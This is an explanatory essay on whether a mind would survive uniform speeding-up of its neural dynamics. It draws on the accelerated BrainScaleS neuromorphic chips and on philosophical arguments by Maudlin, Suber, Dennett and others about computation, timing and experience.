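# Whether a mind survives being sped up: uniform rescaling of neural dynamics and subjective time

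## Brain models that run thousands of times faster than brains

Some electronic chips contain circuits that behave like nerve cells but run a thousand or ten thousand times faster. In each circuit, a voltage rises, leaks away and sets off pulses according to the same equations that neuroscientists use for living neurons. Engineers call hardware modelled on the nervous system neuromorphic, and a group at Heidelberg University in Germany has built the fast kind since 2004 to provide tools for neuroscience and machine learning. The chips also bear on the philosophical question of whether there would still be a mind, and whether it would be the same one, if everything in a brain happened faster by the same factor.

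Billaudelle, Stradmann and colleagues (2019), in *Versatile emulation of spiking neural networks on an accelerated neuromorphic substrate*, put a model of the bee's navigation circuit on one of these chips, reducing the 90 neurons of the model they started from to 18. A virtual insect wandered away from its nest at random for 50 milliseconds, then the circuit took over the steering and brought it home. The whole flight took 200 milliseconds, representing 200 seconds of a real insect's flight. The neurons fired about 30,000 times a second, compared with about 30 in a real insect. A small processor on the same chip simulated the surroundings, which were also sped up, and exchanged sensory signals and steering commands with the circuit every 100 microseconds, equivalent to a tenth of a second for a real insect.

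Eighteen neurons are too few to raise serious questions about experience. But suppose the chip held a faithful model of an entire bee brain, and that bees have experiences. Would the sped-up bee experience its flight, and if so, would the flight seem to last a fifth of a second or more than three minutes?

### How a neuron keeps time

A thin membrane surrounds every neuron and insulates it well, though not perfectly. When current flows into the cell, the charge has to go somewhere, and it collects on the membrane, which therefore acts as a capacitor (a device that stores charge and in doing so holds a voltage). Because the insulation is imperfect, the charge slowly leaks out again. In Neuronal Dynamics' *Integrate-And-Fire Models*, a textbook chapter on the simplest models of this kind, all of it fits into one equation, which in the notation of the Heidelberg group reads:

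C · dV/dt = −g · (V − E) + I

Here V is the voltage across the membrane and E is its resting value. C is the capacitance, the amount of charge the membrane holds per volt. The conductance g measures how easily charge escapes, and I is the incoming current. If the current stops, V decays exponentially towards E, and after a time of C/g about 37 percent of the difference between them remains. This time, called the membrane's time constant, is about 10 milliseconds for a typical neuron. It increases with capacitance because there is more charge to drain per volt, and decreases with conductance because the charge drains faster.

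If inputs arrive fast enough to overcome the leak, the voltage climbs to a threshold and the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse of about one millisecond. The voltage then drops to a reset value and the process starts over. Spikes from one neuron look much alike, so their shape cannot carry information, and modellers treat each one as an event at a single moment. A synapse is the junction through which one neuron's spike affects another. An arriving spike briefly opens a path for current in the receiving cell, which moves the voltage towards or away from the threshold. The effect fades with its own time constant, and its strength is called the synapse's weight.

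Nothing in the equation mentions milliseconds. Divide both sides by g and the only duration left is C/g:

(C/g) · dV/dt = −(V − E) + I/g

If C/g is k times smaller and the input varies k times faster, V passes through the same values in the same order, k times faster. It therefore reaches the threshold k times sooner, and the spikes keep their pattern. This k is the acceleration factor, the number of seconds of modelled biological time that pass in one second of clock time. Uniform rescaling means dividing every duration in a system by the same k and multiplying every rate by it.

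### How the Heidelberg chips get their speed

An engineer who wants a fast neuron therefore needs a small capacitance, a large conductance, or both. Microchips easily provide both. In *Six networks on a universal neuromorphic computing substrate*, Jeltsch, Pfeil and colleagues (2013) explain that a real capacitor represents the membrane on their chip, and that shrinking the components shortens the time constants and leaves room for more neurons. Billaudelle and colleagues (2019) attribute the speed of the newer chips to the capacitances and conductances intrinsic to the technology.

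For a single biological neuron, Jeltsch and colleagues assume a membrane capacitance of 0.2 nanofarads and a typical time constant of 10 milliseconds. *An accurate and flexible analog emulation of AdEx neuron dynamics in silicon* (Billaudelle, Weis and colleagues, 2022) reports a maximum membrane capacitance of about 2.47 picofarads for the newer chip, and time constants between 0.6 and 915 microseconds. A time constant of 10 microseconds, a thousand times shorter than the biological one, is well within that range. The conductances in the table are each capacitance divided by its time constant.

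| | Modelled neuron | Circuit on the chip | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance C | 200 picofarads | 2.47 picofarads | about 81 times smaller |
| Leak conductance g | 20 nanosiemens | 247 nanosiemens | about 12 times larger |
| Time constant C/g | 10 milliseconds | 10 microseconds | 1,000 times shorter |

Most of the acceleration in this example comes from the small capacitor, and a moderately larger leak supplies the rest.

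The synapses need the same treatment. *Accelerated Analog Neuromorphic Computing* (Schemmel, Billaudelle and colleagues, 2020) describes how this works. When a spike reaches a synapse circuit, the circuit releases a current pulse that lasts about 4 nanoseconds and whose height depends on the stored weight. The pulse draws charge from a long wire that serves as a capacitor, and an adjustable resistor recharges the wire over a time roughly a thousand times longer than the pulse. This slower signal drives the membrane, whose time constant is typically about ten times longer still. When the membrane reaches its threshold, the circuit emits a digital pulse and pulls the membrane back to its reset value.

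Real chips follow the equations only approximately, so they don't speed up every process by exactly the same factor. Billaudelle, Weis and colleagues configured 128 circuits to produce a published set of firing patterns, such as regular bursting and a short volley followed by silence. All 128 did, with slight deviations in the timing and number of spikes. Older hardware was less precise. In *Neuromorphic Hardware In The Loop*, Schmitt, Klähn and colleagues (2017) still found a variation of about 10 percent in the membrane time constant after calibrating every neuron.

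### Three generations of hardware

Spikey, the first accelerated chip with spiking neurons from Schemmel's group, dates from 2004 (Schemmel, 2022, *Spike-based Analog Computing with BrainScaleS*). It measures 5 by 5 millimetres, holds 384 neurons and runs 10,000 times faster than biology. Jeltsch and colleagues could use only half of the neurons because one of the chip's two synapse arrays was out of use.

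BrainScaleS-1 followed in 2010 and kept the factor of 10,000, so one microsecond on the hardware stands for 10 milliseconds in a brain. Its builders left a silicon wafer uncut and wired its 384 chips together, making a 20-centimetre disc with about 200,000 neuron circuits and 43 million synapses. By 2017 the installation had grown to 20 such wafers in five cabinets. *An Accelerated LIF Neuronal Network Array* (Aamir, Stradmann and colleagues, 2018) gives the speedup of the first-generation chips as 10,000 to 100,000. Heidelberg University's current web page, *BrainScaleS*, refers to the 20-wafer installation in the past tense. But in July 2026 the access page of EBRAINS, also titled *BrainScaleS*, still offered a first-generation wafer system, and Spikey as a legacy machine. EBRAINS is the European infrastructure that opens the hardware to outside scientists.

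The current generation, BrainScaleS-2, puts 512 neurons and 131,072 synapses on each chip and runs 1,000 times faster than biology. It is ten times slower than BrainScaleS-1 despite having smaller transistors, so the speedup is largely the designers' choice. Users can also adjust it within limits. Ilmberger and Schemmel (2025) note in *The BrainScaleS-2 multi-chip system* that users can lower it if signals between chips arrive too late for a given network. Stradmann, Ilmberger and colleagues (2025), in *Sustainable operation of research infrastructure for novel computing*, counted 13 systems in operation, on which more than 170 researchers ran an average of over 5,700 experiments a day between January 2024 and June 2025. The systems are growing modestly. A fully equipped multi-chip unit connects 24 chips, or about 12,000 neurons, and Ilmberger and Schemmel expect a rack of 120 chips to reach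 61,000 neurons and 15 million synapses. In September 2026, Heinemann and Schemmel (2026) published a further design in *A Unified Interconnection Network for Chiplet-Based Scaling of the BrainScaleS Neuromorphic System*, in which small routing chips link many BrainScaleS-2 chips in a grid. At that time, the design existed only in computer simulation.

As test cases for rescaling, the Heidelberg chips show that engineers can speed up the voltages and spikes in a standard model of neurons ten-thousandfold and get roughly the same behaviour. Nothing about these networks suggests that they have minds, and no accelerated system built so far is known to have one. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, each far more complicated than a capacitor with a leak.

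### Emulation and simulation

Neurogrid, a system with 64,000 neurons on each chip, also uses analog circuits to copy the biophysics of neurons, but it runs at biological speed, according to *A Mixed-Signal Structured AdEx Neuron for Accelerated Neuromorphic Cores* (2018). Its transistors carry only minute currents. They need to because, by the equation, a 2.47-picofarad capacitor has a biological time constant of 10 milliseconds only if the leak is a quarter of a nanosiemens, about a thousandth of the figure in the table. The small currents usually keep power consumption low, and running in real time lets the chip interact directly with events that happen at ordinary speed, which an accelerated chip cannot easily do.

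The BrainScaleS systems and Neurogrid are emulators, physical devices whose voltages and currents follow the same equations as the neurons they model. A numerical simulation instead stores each neuron's voltage as a number. For each small step of model time, the program calculates how much the voltages change, works out which neurons have fired, and delivers their spikes to the synapses concerned. Steps that require more work take longer, so a simulation's acceleration factor varies with the model and the computer. An emulator's acceleration factor is set by its components, and all its circuits work at the same time. Jeltsch and colleagues found the same factor of 10,000 for every network they ran, whatever its size.

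In *Demonstrating the Advantages of Analog Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware*, Schmidt, Grübl and colleagues (2024) compared analog and digital systems on a well-known model of a small patch of cortex, the brain's outer layer. They counted synaptic events, each the arrival of one spike at one synapse. BrainScaleS-1, the analog system, processed 162 billion per second. The fastest digital system in the comparison processed 19 billion, and NEST, a widely used simulation program, processed 1.8 billion. They explain that calculations that must be done one after another limit a digital machine's speed with small networks, while the traffic of spikes between processors limits it with large ones.

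The comparison was made by the team that built the winning system, and it favors that hardware in two ways. First, it leaves out the time needed to set up the wafer and read out the results, which makes a run covering 10 seconds of biological time take about 10 seconds of real time. The speed helps only in long or repeated runs, such as the one that covered more than a year of biological time for the patch of cortex in 53 minutes. Second, the model had to be reduced from 80,000 neurons to 7,712, and from 300 million synapses to 2.4 million, to fit on the wafer. An emulator needs a separate circuit for each neuron, while a digital processor can simulate many neurons in turn on the same hardware, though a larger model then takes longer to run.

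The analog circuits also cannot be stopped, as Heinemann and Schemmel point out. The voltage on a capacitor keeps changing, and a second on the clock always corresponds to the same stretch of model time. In a simulation, the neuron's history is a series of stored numbers, and the series is the same whether the computer produces it evenly, in bursts, or with an hour's break between two of the numbers. Running a simulation faster is therefore a different operation from building a faster emulator, and someone could accept that a mind survives the first but doubt that it survives the second.

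### What it would mean for a mind to survive

"The mind survives being sped up" can mean that the fast system still has experiences and thoughts of some kind. It can also mean that the fast system has the same mental states as the slow brain, in the same order. If the slow brain would have smelled coffee, remembered a kitchen and then felt homesick, the fast system does too. Or it can mean that the fast system is the same person as the slow one.

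Some of these claims can be true while others are false. A brain that tolerated acceleration badly might still have a mind, though a confused one with quite different states. An accelerated copy might go through exactly the same states in the same order as the original, but many people would deny that it was the same person if the original still existed. Conversely, anaesthesia and strokes can disrupt the order of people's mental states, and we still consider them the same people. Evidence about neural dynamics bears most directly on whether the states and their order are preserved. It does little to resolve questions of personal identity, which are just as hard to settle for copies that run at normal speed.

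There are three main views of what acceleration does to a mind. On the first, a system that goes through the same process faster has the same mind. On the second, a mind can run at any pace as long as its body and its world keep up with it. On the third, a mind needs particular physical rates, and a system that runs too far from them has a different mind or none.

People who think speed makes no difference often start from computational functionalism, the view that having a mind means carrying out the right kind of computation, whatever the material. Two machines carry out the same computation if they go through the same steps in the same order, and on the usual understanding the steps can take any amount of time. For such a functionalist, it also should not matter whether an emulator or a simulation runs the computation.

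If speed makes no difference, the sped-up whole-brain bee imagined earlier has whatever mind the slow one has, wherever it flies. If only relative speed matters, it is no worse off than the slow one in the simulated meadow, because the meadow also runs a thousand times faster. It would run into trouble if someone connected the chip to a real meadow, where one second of wind would last nearly seventeen minutes in the bee's own dynamics. If a mind needs particular physical rates, speeding up the meadow along with the brain does not help.

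## The view that speed makes no difference to a mind

The view that the sped-up bee has whatever mind the slow one has usually rests on the idea that a computation can take any amount of time. A machine table makes this idea precise by listing what a machine does next for each state it can be in and each symbol it can read. For example, a machine that checks whether a row of digits contains an even or an odd number of ones has two states, Even and Odd. A 1 makes it switch states and a 0 leaves it where it is. Given the digits 1, 1, 0, 1, it starts in Even and goes to Odd, Even, Even and Odd. The table doesn't specify how long a step takes, so the machine performs the same computation whether it finishes in a microsecond or reads one digit per century.

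A computational functionalist would say the same of a mind, though its table would be vastly larger. If a pain consists in going through certain states in a certain order, a machine that goes through them faster has the same pain. An emulator's voltages change smoothly instead of in steps, but uniform rescaling preserves their order too.

Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, applied this reasoning to slowing a mind down. A computer's clock can tick arbitrarily slowly without changing what the machine computes. The computer could run one cycle every 1,000 years, and its owners could take it apart and scatter the pieces between cycles. If functionalism is true, a conscious episode could then take billions of years. Maudlin found this "exceedingly odd" but saw no way to turn the oddness into a rational objection, even though the rest of his paper tries to refute functionalism.

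Still, leaving time out of the table doesn't prove that time doesn't matter, just as leaving altitude off a street map doesn't prove that hills make no difference to cyclists. The functionalist needs a separate reason to think that the table contains everything a mind depends on, and the best candidate concerns what the subject could notice.

### What the subject could notice

Suppose that at noon a woman's brain and body speed up a thousandfold, along with everything around her. She counts to sixty while watching a clock, and the second hand goes round once, because it has sped up too. A friend asks whether anything feels different, and she says no. Her answer depends on her brain states, which occur in the same sequence as they would have without the speedup. If she thought "everything is fast today," her brain would be in a state that the original sequence lacks, and the rescaling would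 not have been uniform.

She could not detect a difference by introspection, memory or careful testing, all of which would fail in the same way. To conclude that her experience is also the same, the functionalist adds the premise that two experiences are the same if no difference between them could ever affect what the subject thinks, remembers or says. This premise is attractive because, without it, her experience could fade by half while she remained sincerely convinced that it hadn't.

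Opponents reject this premise. To do so, they have to allow for cases like one that the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn described in 1980, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reprints. Chips gradually replace someone's brain cells, each with the same inputs and outputs as the cell it replaces. The person goes on talking exactly as before, but at some point stops meaning anything by the words. Functionalists and people who take this possibility seriously both expect identical reports, so such reports cannot settle which side is right.

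Speeding up a brain is a milder change than replacing its cells with chips, though. Someone who thinks that minds require living tissue can still doubt that the same tissue would lose anything by doing the same things in the same order, only faster. So the argument from reports can appeal to people who reject functionalism, provided they accept the premise about differences that nobody could notice.

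### Suber's knob

Suber's *Mind and Baud Rate* (1989) uses "baud rate" for the speed at which the parts of a system exchange information. Suber imagines a knob that slows the electricity and chemistry in a brain and changes nothing else. He asks whether turning it down would make the mind cut out at some setting or dim gradually. He also asks whether the critical speed, if there is one, would be a constant of nature or would depend on something physical, such as the distance between the parts.

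The remaining possibility is that lowering the speed only makes the mind slower. Suber's extreme case replaces the pulses between neurons with pennies that people carry from one pail to another. The pails could be light years apart, and a penny carried at a walking pace of five kilometres an hour would take more than 200 million years to cross one light year. If speed is irrelevant, the pails have a mind as long as the pennies move in the right pattern.

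Suber's case for taking this view seriously depends on the time a signal takes to travel from one neuron to another. Nobody notices jerks of that length in their own consciousness. Perhaps the gaps are too short to notice, like the interval between film frames. If so, a slowed mind would notice the longer gaps, and its experience would become jerky. Or perhaps a mind that consists of these exchanges has nothing with which to perceive the gaps between them, just as a fingertip cannot feel the space between the nucleus and the electrons in its own atoms. In that case, the length of the gaps doesn't matter. In a note added in 2000, Suber wrote that such a mind "could be just as sharp, only slower".

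He also suggests repeatedly switching an intelligent machine off for n seconds and on for n seconds, asking whether it noticed anything, and then trying a larger n. A machine that resumes in exactly the state in which it stopped should always answer no. People know they have been asleep because they wake up in a different state from the one they fell asleep in. But the machine would answer no even if its experience had been breaking up, so the experiment has the same weakness as the woman's report to her friend.

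Suber accepts that speed sometimes matters. An inflated balloon shrinks when its air cools, because the molecules inside move more slowly. But the words of a book seem to add up to the same story at any reading speed. Although human readers could not follow the story at one word a year, he points out that this may only reflect what human brains are used to. Much of the dispute is about whether a mind is more like air pressure or more like a story. Pressure is a physical quantity with seconds in its units, so it changes when the motion behind it speeds up or slows down, whereas a story is an order of events. The knob and the pails help people imagine that minds are like stories, but they provide little independent reason to believe it.

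### Slowness and the Chinese room

Suber uses the same idea against a famous objection to functionalism, John Searle's Chinese room (1980). In Searle's example, a man who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook for manipulating Chinese symbols and gives sensible answers to Chinese questions without understanding any of them. Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. Suber thinks much of the example's appeal comes from the man's slowness. He shuffles symbols by hand far more slowly than a brain works, and people hesitate to credit anything so slow with thought. If speed is irrelevant, that hesitation is a prejudice, and much of the example's appeal rests on it.

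Steven Pinker made a similar complaint in 1997, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia. Light consists of electromagnetic waves, but someone who waves a magnet by hand sees no light, because the waves are too slow. Pinker thought that concluding from Searle's slow room that fast computation isn't understanding would be as silly as concluding from the magnet that light isn't electromagnetic waves. But his comparison also supports the view that speed matters. Slow electromagnetic waves really are invisible, so perhaps slow computation isn't understanding, even though it is the same kind of process. Searle's stated reason, that handling symbols by their shapes cannot supply their meanings, does not involve speed. If he is right, working a billion times faster would not help the man in the room understand Chinese. Suber's point weakens the intuition but does not affect this argument.

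Anyone who drops the speed requirement also has to reconsider whether many slow systems could think. Suber mentions anthills, swamps and the US mail, all of which exchange information among their parts. He doesn't conclude that they think, because only an extremely small share of possible patterns would support intelligence, and a natural system is very unlikely to have such a pattern by chance.

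### A pause of a thousand years

Uniform rescaling only changes a brain's speed, but a computer can also stop completely and start again. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of fourteen objections to consciousness in digital machines, quotes questions Shiller had raised about this. If a computation halts midway through an experience and resumes after 1,000 years, does the experience stretch over the interval, or does the subject feel nothing? If a machine's clock ticks once in a millennium, does it have experiences only periodically?

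Pauses of this sort are routine in language models. Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, points out that a model produces text in small pieces called tokens, each through a separate computation. An operator can suspend the process between tokens for any length of time without changing the output. A brain can't be paused this freely, because if someone could pause a child in the middle of a catch, the ball would keep moving. In practice, the hardware often fills the gaps with work on other people's conversations. Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, supposes that each conversation would have a mind if run alone, and asks how many minds there are when conversations share hardware in this way. He finds two coherent answers, that many minds are interwoven in the same hardware and that there is at most one, and sees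 no clear way to choose between them.

The simplest reply for a functionalist is that the subject feels nothing during the pause and then carries on without noticing it. This fits Maudlin's principle that what someone experiences at a given time depends entirely on what the brain is doing at that time, since a paused machine is doing nothing. But it implies that the machine with the millennial clock has flashes of experience separated by centuries, and that an ordinary computer has billions of flashes a second. The subject would not notice the gaps, but it is hard to say what a single flash could contain, because one step of a computation seems too little for a thought or even a twinge.

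A functionalist could instead attribute the experience to the run as a whole, as a plot belongs to a whole novel. It would then be a mistake to ask what the subject feels in the 500th year of the pause. This avoids the flashes, but it is hard to reconcile with Maudlin's principle and with his observation that people can date their experiences quite precisely, such as a toothache at 12:05.

Functionalists can also concede that some interruptions matter and add conditions to the theory. The essay *Implementational considerations for digital consciousness* describes a "brain transducer", a machine that takes in a frozen brain, disassembles it, and builds a new frozen brain from fresh atoms, in the state that the old one would have reached next. If each new brain is fed back in, the machine produces the right states in the right order, but every brain in the series is frozen. The essay treats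 it as a serious possibility that the series would have no unified experience, or no experience at all, even if functionalism is true. One way to exclude such cases is to require that the parts of a mind persist from one state to the next.

That requirement has nothing to do with speed, since the worry would remain even if a transducer produced brains faster than a living brain changes state. A brain slowed by Suber's knob would meet the requirement at any setting above zero. The accelerated Heidelberg circuits would also meet it, as far as continuity goes, because each modelled neuron keeps the same capacitor throughout. It is harder to say whether paused simulations would.

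Campero and colleagues suggest that functionalists could also include timing in the definition of a computation, as theorists of real-time computing do. They think this would depart from functionalism as strictly stated but keep its spirit. Functionalists who did this would have to give up the claim that speed makes no difference.

### A program in a drawer

Suber then considers a speed of zero. A disk in a drawer may hold an intelligent program, and a copy of a computer's memory taken halfway through a run records the computer's entire state at that moment. If a mind survives at every speed, it would seem to survive in these stored bits too. The bits amount to one large binary number, so some numbers would seem to be sentient. Suber later corrected this, arguing that bits form a program only under some rule for reading them, and numbers don't come with such rules.

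A functionalist can resist the slippery slope from slow to stopped at an earlier point. Suppose one step of a computation normally takes a second. At a billionth of the speed it takes about 32 years, but the next state still arrives, as it does at any speed above zero. The lack of a minimum speed doesn't mean that a stopped computation is still running, just as the lack of a smallest positive number doesn't make zero positive. On this account, the mind stops when its states stop producing one another, and doesn't fade as the computation slows.

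Running a program means that its states cause one another, at whatever rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports Daniel Dennett's remark that a program lying on a shelf cannot cause anything, not even a simple addition. It also repeats David Chalmers's parody of Searle's reasoning, which concludes that following a recipe cannot be enough to make a cake, because recipes are mere syntax, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly. Something has to carry the recipe out, but the parody does not depend on how quickly that happens.

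Pruss (2024), in *Computation*, argues that causal dependence between successive states is not enough for computation. The paper imagines a machine that stirs a tank of black and white paint forever. By chance, a drawing of the first step of a program appears after n years, the second after 2n years, and so on to the end. Each drawing causally depends on the one before, but Pruss denies that the tank is computing, because a tiny change to the paint in one drawing would probably turn the next into garbage. A real computer ignores small differences in voltage and responds in an orderly way to large ones. So computation also requires that the right states would have followed if the earlier ones had been different. The long wait between drawings is irrelevant to this objection, which applies equally to a tank that produces a drawing every second.

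Maudlin's main argument attacks this condition. He designs a machine called Olympia, in which an arm moves along a row of water troughs, filling and emptying them exactly as a supposedly conscious program would for one particular input. The arm moves the same way whatever the troughs contain, so by itself it computes nothing of interest. Maudlin then attaches machinery that would take over if any trough held the wrong contents. With this backup, Olympia would respond correctly to any input and so counts as running the program, although for the original input the backup never moves. The functionalist has to say that attaching motionless parts makes an unconscious machine conscious. *The Causal History of Computational Activity* (1991) replies that in a genuine computation the input actively causes what happens, and that in Olympia it does not. Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, says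 that Maudlin misunderstands the difference between an algorithm and the actual computations. If Maudlin is right, functionalism fails at every speed, so Olympia gives no reason to think that a mind could survive at one speed and not at another.

### The same states, but how much experience?

If functionalism is true, or if differences that a subject could never notice are not real differences, a uniformly sped-up mind has the same mental states in the same order. The sped-up system therefore has a mind if the original did, and a network that has no mind at biological speed would not acquire one at ten thousand times that speed.

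Having the same states does not make the fast system the same person, as the earlier case of the accelerated copy illustrated. Most people would probably say that a person survives when Suber's knob changes the pace of their living brain, but they would say so because the same brain is still there.

The order of the states also does not settle how much experience there is. Suppose a brain has a toothache for five minutes. If the same brain ran a thousand times faster, the toothache would end in 0.3 seconds, and the subject would still report that it lasted five minutes. Perhaps the subject had five minutes' worth of pain, because everything that could measure the pain from inside came out the same. Or perhaps the subject had 0.3 seconds of pain and a false belief about its length. In Maudlin's formulation of functionalism, the right computation supports an experience for as long as the computation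 takes. Taken literally, this means that a toothache on his millennial machine would last billions of years, but it does not imply anything about whether that toothache is worse than an ordinary one. A functionalist may add that the computation determines the amount of pain as well as its character, but the arguments from sequence and from reports do not establish this extra claim.

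## The view that only speed relative to the surroundings matters

A functionalist can accept that a sped-up brain goes through the same states in the same order and still think that speed matters, because the brain has to deal with cars, weather and other people, which do not speed up with it. Dennett (1987) argued in *Fast Thinking* that a creature that cannot work out what is going on around it quickly enough to fend for itself is not practically intelligent, however complex it is. On his view, only relative speed counts. In a universe where the events that mattered unfolded a hundred times more slowly, an intelligence could also run a hundred times more slowly and lose nothing. If it were moved to our universe, it would be "worse than moronic".

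Dennett then imagines two machines that run the same program, one of them a million times slower than the other. A person needs about half a second to start stepping out of the way of a car, and the slow machine would need almost six days. Both machines compute the same function, but only the fast one can steer a body through the world. Dennett thinks this is reason enough to call only the fast one a mind. He does not believe there is a critical speed at which a mind appears. Slowing down the outside world, if that made sense, would help the slow machine as much as speeding up the machine would.

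Dennett made the argument in a reply to Searle. Both thought that the brain has special causal powers, but for Dennett the power that matters is doing the right things in time. He illustrates this with *Flatland*, Edwin Abbott's 1884 story about intelligent beings in a two-dimensional world. A critic had objected that flat creatures could not think, because in two dimensions even five things cannot all be wired to one another without wires crossing. Dennett answers that signals can take turns at the crossings, as cars do at traffic lights. A flat brain could therefore have any pattern of connections, but it would be slower.

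He suspected that living tissue might have a similar advantage over electronics. If the molecules inside each neuron do much of the computing, a chip that copied all of them might not keep up with a brain. He was willing to bet that anything that got around in the world as cleverly as the robot C-3PO in *Star Wars* would be controlled by an organic brain. The Heidelberg chips run a thousand times faster than living neurons, but they don't settle the bet because they use a simplified model that leaves the molecules out.

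### Two speeds in one argument

In Dennett's argument, Suber distinguishes the internal rate, at which the parts of a system exchange information, from the external rate, at which the system must run to survive in changing surroundings. Dennett's case concerns the external rate, but a creature that copes with its surroundings must already have something like intelligence going on among its neurons. If Dennett is right that only relative speed matters, there is no minimum internal rate. Even the pails and pennies could then make up an intelligence, though it would need very slow surroundings to show it.

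Dennett's case for withholding the word "mind" from an intelligence too slow for its surroundings is much stronger as an account of practical intelligence than as an account of who has experiences. Suppose a slow intelligence is doing a sum with its eyes shut when something moves it from its own slow universe to ours. Its neurons carry on as before and it finishes the sum. If having a mind meant keeping up with the surroundings, it would have stopped having one halfway through the sum, although nothing inside it changed. Dennett also raises the case of people with Parkinson's disease, some of whom may have brains that are greatly slowed but otherwise normal. He points out that the condition is crippling whether or not this is so. He is right, but few people would conclude that a patient who thinks slowly has less of a mind. Nor would they conclude this about a completely paralysed person,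 who cannot steer a body at any speed.

Suber also reports a casual remark by Douglas Hofstadter that two people may be separate selves because neurons communicate quickly within a brain but slowly, through speech and behaviour, between brains. If so, relative speed would help determine where a mind ends. Speeding up one brain in an unchanged world would separate it more sharply from other people, and slowing it down would blur the boundary. But Suber notes that a neuron reaches particular neurons in its own brain, whereas a remark affects a listener's brain only in a general way, so speed is not the only difference between talking to oneself and talking to others.

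### Deadlines

In the 1990s, Tim van Gelder and Robert Port raised a different objection to models of the mind that leave out time. A computational model of choosing between two routes might list the steps (compare the distances, compare the traffic, pick one) without saying how long any of them takes. Real choices take time, and the traffic may change while someone is still choosing. As Ritchie and Klein summarize the objection in *Computing in the nick of time*, computational theories leave out how mental processes occur in real time, so cognitive science should prefer dynamical models, which are equations that describe how quantities change over time. The membrane equation is a simple example.

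This objection is weaker against uniform rescaling than it may seem. Dynamical models contain durations, but so does the membrane equation, which keeps its form under uniform rescaling. A dynamical theory of choosing would likewise predict the same hesitations at the same points if the traffic also sped up. So van Gelder and Port give a reason to care about timing, but that timing can still be relative to the surroundings.

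Andy Clark replied to them in 1998. According to Ritchie and Klein, he accepted that timing matters a great deal to physical computers, but only because it limits which physical systems can count as carrying out which abstract computations. On his view, the abstract computation is still timeless. Ritchie and Klein go further and make timing part of the task.

The main example is the version of the video game *Pac-Man* for the Atari 2600, a home console. The television drew one line of the picture every 63.6 microseconds, and the console had no dedicated memory for the image, so its processor had to change the description of the maze while the electron beam was partway across the screen. If it made the change too late, the right half of the line would be wrong, and if too early, the left half. The programmers could not draw the round dots that Pac-Man eats in the time available, so they used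 rectangles, which the rules of the game alone cannot explain.

Engineers call this real-time computing, and they classify deadlines by what happens when a system misses one. Missing a hard deadline means total failure. A result that misses a firm deadline is useless, though the system can survive an occasional miss. A result that misses a soft deadline gradually loses value. Ritchie and Klein argue that knowing when something ought to happen does not explain how a machine reliably does it then, in response to the idea that a timeless computation could include the due time in its answer. They suggest that the brain is also a computer with real-time deadlines.

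Even if timing is essential to much of what minds do, it is still relative timing. The Atari's processor had to keep time with the television's beam. If the console, the television and the player all ran a thousand times faster, the beam would draw a line every 63.6 nanoseconds and the processor would still keep up, but the game would fail if only the console ran faster.

Whether timing is also essential to having a mind depends on cases where nothing outside sets a deadline, such as dreaming or adding up numbers in bed. Timing still matters inside the brain, because two spikes add up in a neuron only if the second arrives before the effect of the first has faded. Uniform rescaling shortens the fading and the interval between the spikes by the same factor, so the spikes still add up. On this account, the parts of a mind have to keep time with one another, but they have to keep time with the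 world only when the mind is acting in it.

### A falling cup

Tomasik (2011), in *Sentience and clock speed*, quotes Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky on what an accelerated mind connected to the ordinary world would see. In their example, someone drops a coffee mug, and an emulated human running a thousand times faster than the original brain watches it sink towards the floor while finishing the morning newspaper and sending a few emails.

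An object that falls a height h takes √(2h/g) seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. A one-metre fall therefore takes 0.45 seconds, during which a brain running at k = 1,000 goes through as much activity as an ordinary brain does in seven and a half minutes. The table gives equivalent times for other events, assuming that a person pauses for a fifth of a second before replying and speaks 150 words a minute.

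| Event | By the clock | In model time at k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A cup falls one metre | 0.45 seconds | 7.5 minutes |
| A person pauses before replying | 0.2 seconds | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| The person says one word | 0.4 seconds | 6 minutes 40 seconds |
| The person finishes a ten-second answer | 10 seconds | 2 hours 47 minutes |
| The person sleeps for eight hours | 8 hours | 333 days |

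A fast mind with an ordinary human arm would do better than a person at catching the cup. This is consistent with Dennett's argument, since all of his examples are of minds that are too slow. The arm takes a third of a second to reach the cup, and an ordinary person needs another fifth of a second to react, so the cup hits the floor first. The fast mind reacts almost at once by the clock and has about two minutes of model time to plan the catch. But it then has to watch its own arm creep towards the cup for five and a half minutes of model time, and no human brain has ever had to deal with such conditions.

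A fast mind with human-like hearing would hear no speech at all, not even very slow speech. A voice with a pitch of 200 hertz vibrates 200 times a second, which is once every five seconds in model time, and people can't hear anything slower than about 20 vibrations a second. The mind's eyes would also collect only a thousandth of the usual light in each second of model time, so an ordinary room would look very dark.

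Speeding up a brain alone is therefore not uniform rescaling. If the woman had sped up at noon but the clock had not, she would have been surprised at how slowly it moved, and her brain would have gone through quite different states from then on.

### What happens when accelerated chips meet the world

Engineers who build accelerated hardware have run into this mismatch, and the easiest way around it is to speed up the world as well. Wunderlich, Kungl and colleagues (2019) did this in *Demonstrating Advantages of Neuromorphic Computation*, with a simplified version of the video game Pong on a BrainScaleS-2 prototype with 32 neurons and 1,024 synapses. A ball bounces around a square field with walls on three sides, and the network moves a paddle along the fourth side to catch it.

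A small processor on the chip runs the game. It divides the field into 32 columns, one for each neuron, and in each round it sends the network 20 spikes, 10 microseconds apart, through the synapses that represent the ball's column. The paddle moves toward the column of the neuron that fires most often. The processor then calculates a reward, which is highest if that column is the ball's own. It adjusts the synapses according to whether the reward was better or worse than usual, moves the ball and the paddle one small step, and begins the next round. After 50,000 rounds, which took about 25 seconds, or almost seven hours in biological time, a calibrated chip could catch the ball in about 93 percent of its possible positions.

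In the game Wunderlich and colleagues built, the ball moves only after the network has responded. A chip that ran ten times slower could therefore have learned the game just as well over ten times as long. Real surroundings keep changing whether or not the network has responded.

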